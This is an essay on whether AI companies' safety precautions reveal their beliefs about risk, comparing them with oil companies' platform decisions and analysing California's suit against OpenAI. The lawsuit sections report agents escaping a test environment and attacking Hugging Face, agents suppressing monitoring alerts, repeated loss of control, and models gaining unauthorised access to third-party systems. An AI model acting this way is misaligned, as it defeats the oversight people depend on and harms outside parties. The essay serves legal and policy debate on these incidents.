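Safety work also helps AI companies win customers and recruit staff. A bank wants an AI system that won't leak its data or deceive its employees, and many researchers prefer to work for a company they consider responsible. A raised deck brought Shell no such benefits, except perhaps a little goodwill when it announced the plan. A typical AI precaution is therefore weaker evidence of fear than a raised deck that cost the same.

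No company can hedge against human extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit. Baccelli's election expert had much the same reason not to bet on the disaster she expected. A company certain that AI would kill everyone could have the same insurance policies and investments as one that found the idea ridiculous, so the lack of a hedge shows almost nothing about what either believes.

Hedges against smaller disasters do exist. The lawyers for Public Citizen and its allies quote a 2016 magazine profile in which Altman said he prepared for survival, partly in case AI attacked people. Because he was protecting himself, this is closer to the oil companies' platforms than anything in a safety framework is. But survival supplies are cheap for a rich man and just as useful in an epidemic or a war, and he told a journalist about them. They show that he didn't dismiss the danger, but he had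 already said so in public.

Insurance looks more promising as evidence, because a company can buy it against large losses short of extinction. But Anthropic's filing suggests that insurers won't sell enough cover at any price. If so, a gap in Anthropic's coverage doesn't show how much it wanted to buy.

### Where the oil comparison would hold

The argument about oil companies would also apply to an AI company that secretly and voluntarily spent a lot of money to protect itself against a harm it was playing down in public. It would be hard to explain such spending as publicity, legal compliance or routine caution, and the company would have made public statements that could be insincere.

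No public AI case meets all of these conditions, and neither does the best-known oil case. The table compares Mobil's Sable allowance with the AI cases that come closest.

| Measure | Secret? | Costly? | Voluntary? | Did the firm play the harm down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobil's Sable allowance | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until the press reported it | Probably | Mostly | No |
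| Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up | At first | No | In part | Slightly |
| Meta's part in METR's pilot assessment | No | Probably not | Yes | It rarely mentioned it |

Meta may offer a better case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, records that Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks. It also credits them, particularly Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, with making the strongest case of any major company against such fears. An expensive, undisclosed precaution against a model escaping control would therefore be much more revealing at Meta than at Anthropic. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has since acknowledged concerns about cybersecurity, biological risk and keeping control of superintelligence, so the contrast is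 now less sharp.

The difference between Google and its subsidiary DeepMind resembles the one between Exxon and Imperial. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be "missing out", while DeepMind's leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But DeepMind publishes its safety framework, so an observer doesn't have to uncover a hidden belief. Pichai and DeepMind's leaders may just disagree, or emphasise different things to different audiences.

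More ordinary harms might offer a closer match to the oil companies' case. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice, and Florida alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe for general use. No one has reported finding a financial reserve for such injuries at OpenAI. If discovery showed that the company had quietly set aside a large sum for them while assuring parents that they were very rare, the reserve would be good evidence of what its finance staff expected.

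### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test whether a company's own warnings make a harm foreseeable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, under state public nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

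The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

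Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them matters for belief, because only employees who ignored them would have known that something was wrong. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Foreseeability requires less than actual knowledge, because it generally depends on what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have expected. OpenAI had warned about such attacks for years, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have imagined one. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its agents' role, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", KQED reported.

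General warnings only partly support the state's case. A shipping company knows that ships sink, but a particular sinking may still be an accident that no reasonable owner would have prevented. Bonta therefore needs to show what was wrong with this test. In an August letter from a group of states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. The company had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting high-risk cyber activity. There can be a good reason to do that, since researchers can't measure how well a model hacks if filters block every attempt, but it makes checking the isolation much more important.

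The isolated test environment was a precaution that OpenAI would have had less need for if it had considered the model harmless. Like a raised deck, it suggests that the company didn't dismiss the danger. OpenAI's apparent failure to check the isolation suggests that the people running the test thought an escape unlikely, or that nobody asked how likely it was. That failure could help California prove carelessness, but it would make it harder to argue that anyone at OpenAI expected the attack.

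OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Mills reports a disclosure by Anthropic that supports this: four of its models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. But if the whole industry knew of the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee. The reply helps OpenAI more if its rivals discovered their own incidents only after the attack.

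California also accuses OpenAI of deception, alleging that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control when it did not. These alleged facts are nearly the reverse of Mobil's case. If the state can prove them, it won't need to infer what OpenAI believed from its precautions, because it can compare the safeguards the company described with those it used. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

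### Precautions as admissions

Bonta's suit also shows how a company's openness can be used against it. He cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. His lawyers write that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri says the company's improvements since the attack include publishing detailed reports. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that the company should publish fewer, especially since rules like Rule 407 protect repairs more clearly than they protect reports.

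A dispute in February 2026 shows how this could affect a company's risk ratings. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework required for that rating, and so of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

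If OpenAI had rated the model lower, the group would have had no such case. Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, so the dispute gives them a reason to set high thresholds, make vague promises and avoid tests that might produce an alarming result. None of this would make the models safer, and outsiders would learn less about them.

But silence can also hurt a company in court. California's lawyers accuse OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, and treat this as a further reason for the court to step in. The law also requires companies to disclose some things. Securities law helps explain why Anthropic kept its insurance warning in an amended filing that plaintiffs quoted within days, and SB 53 requires companies to publish the frameworks.

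Courts and critics can fairly infer from a precaution that a company was aware of a danger, which AI companies rarely deny. Inferring that the company expected the harm is usually bad reasoning, for the same reasons as with the oil platforms, and it punishes the companies that wrote most down. Courts can reduce this problem by judging companies on what they should have known. If a company is liable for failing to check its test environment, whether or not it predicted an escape, it has much less to gain by keeping the prediction out of its records.
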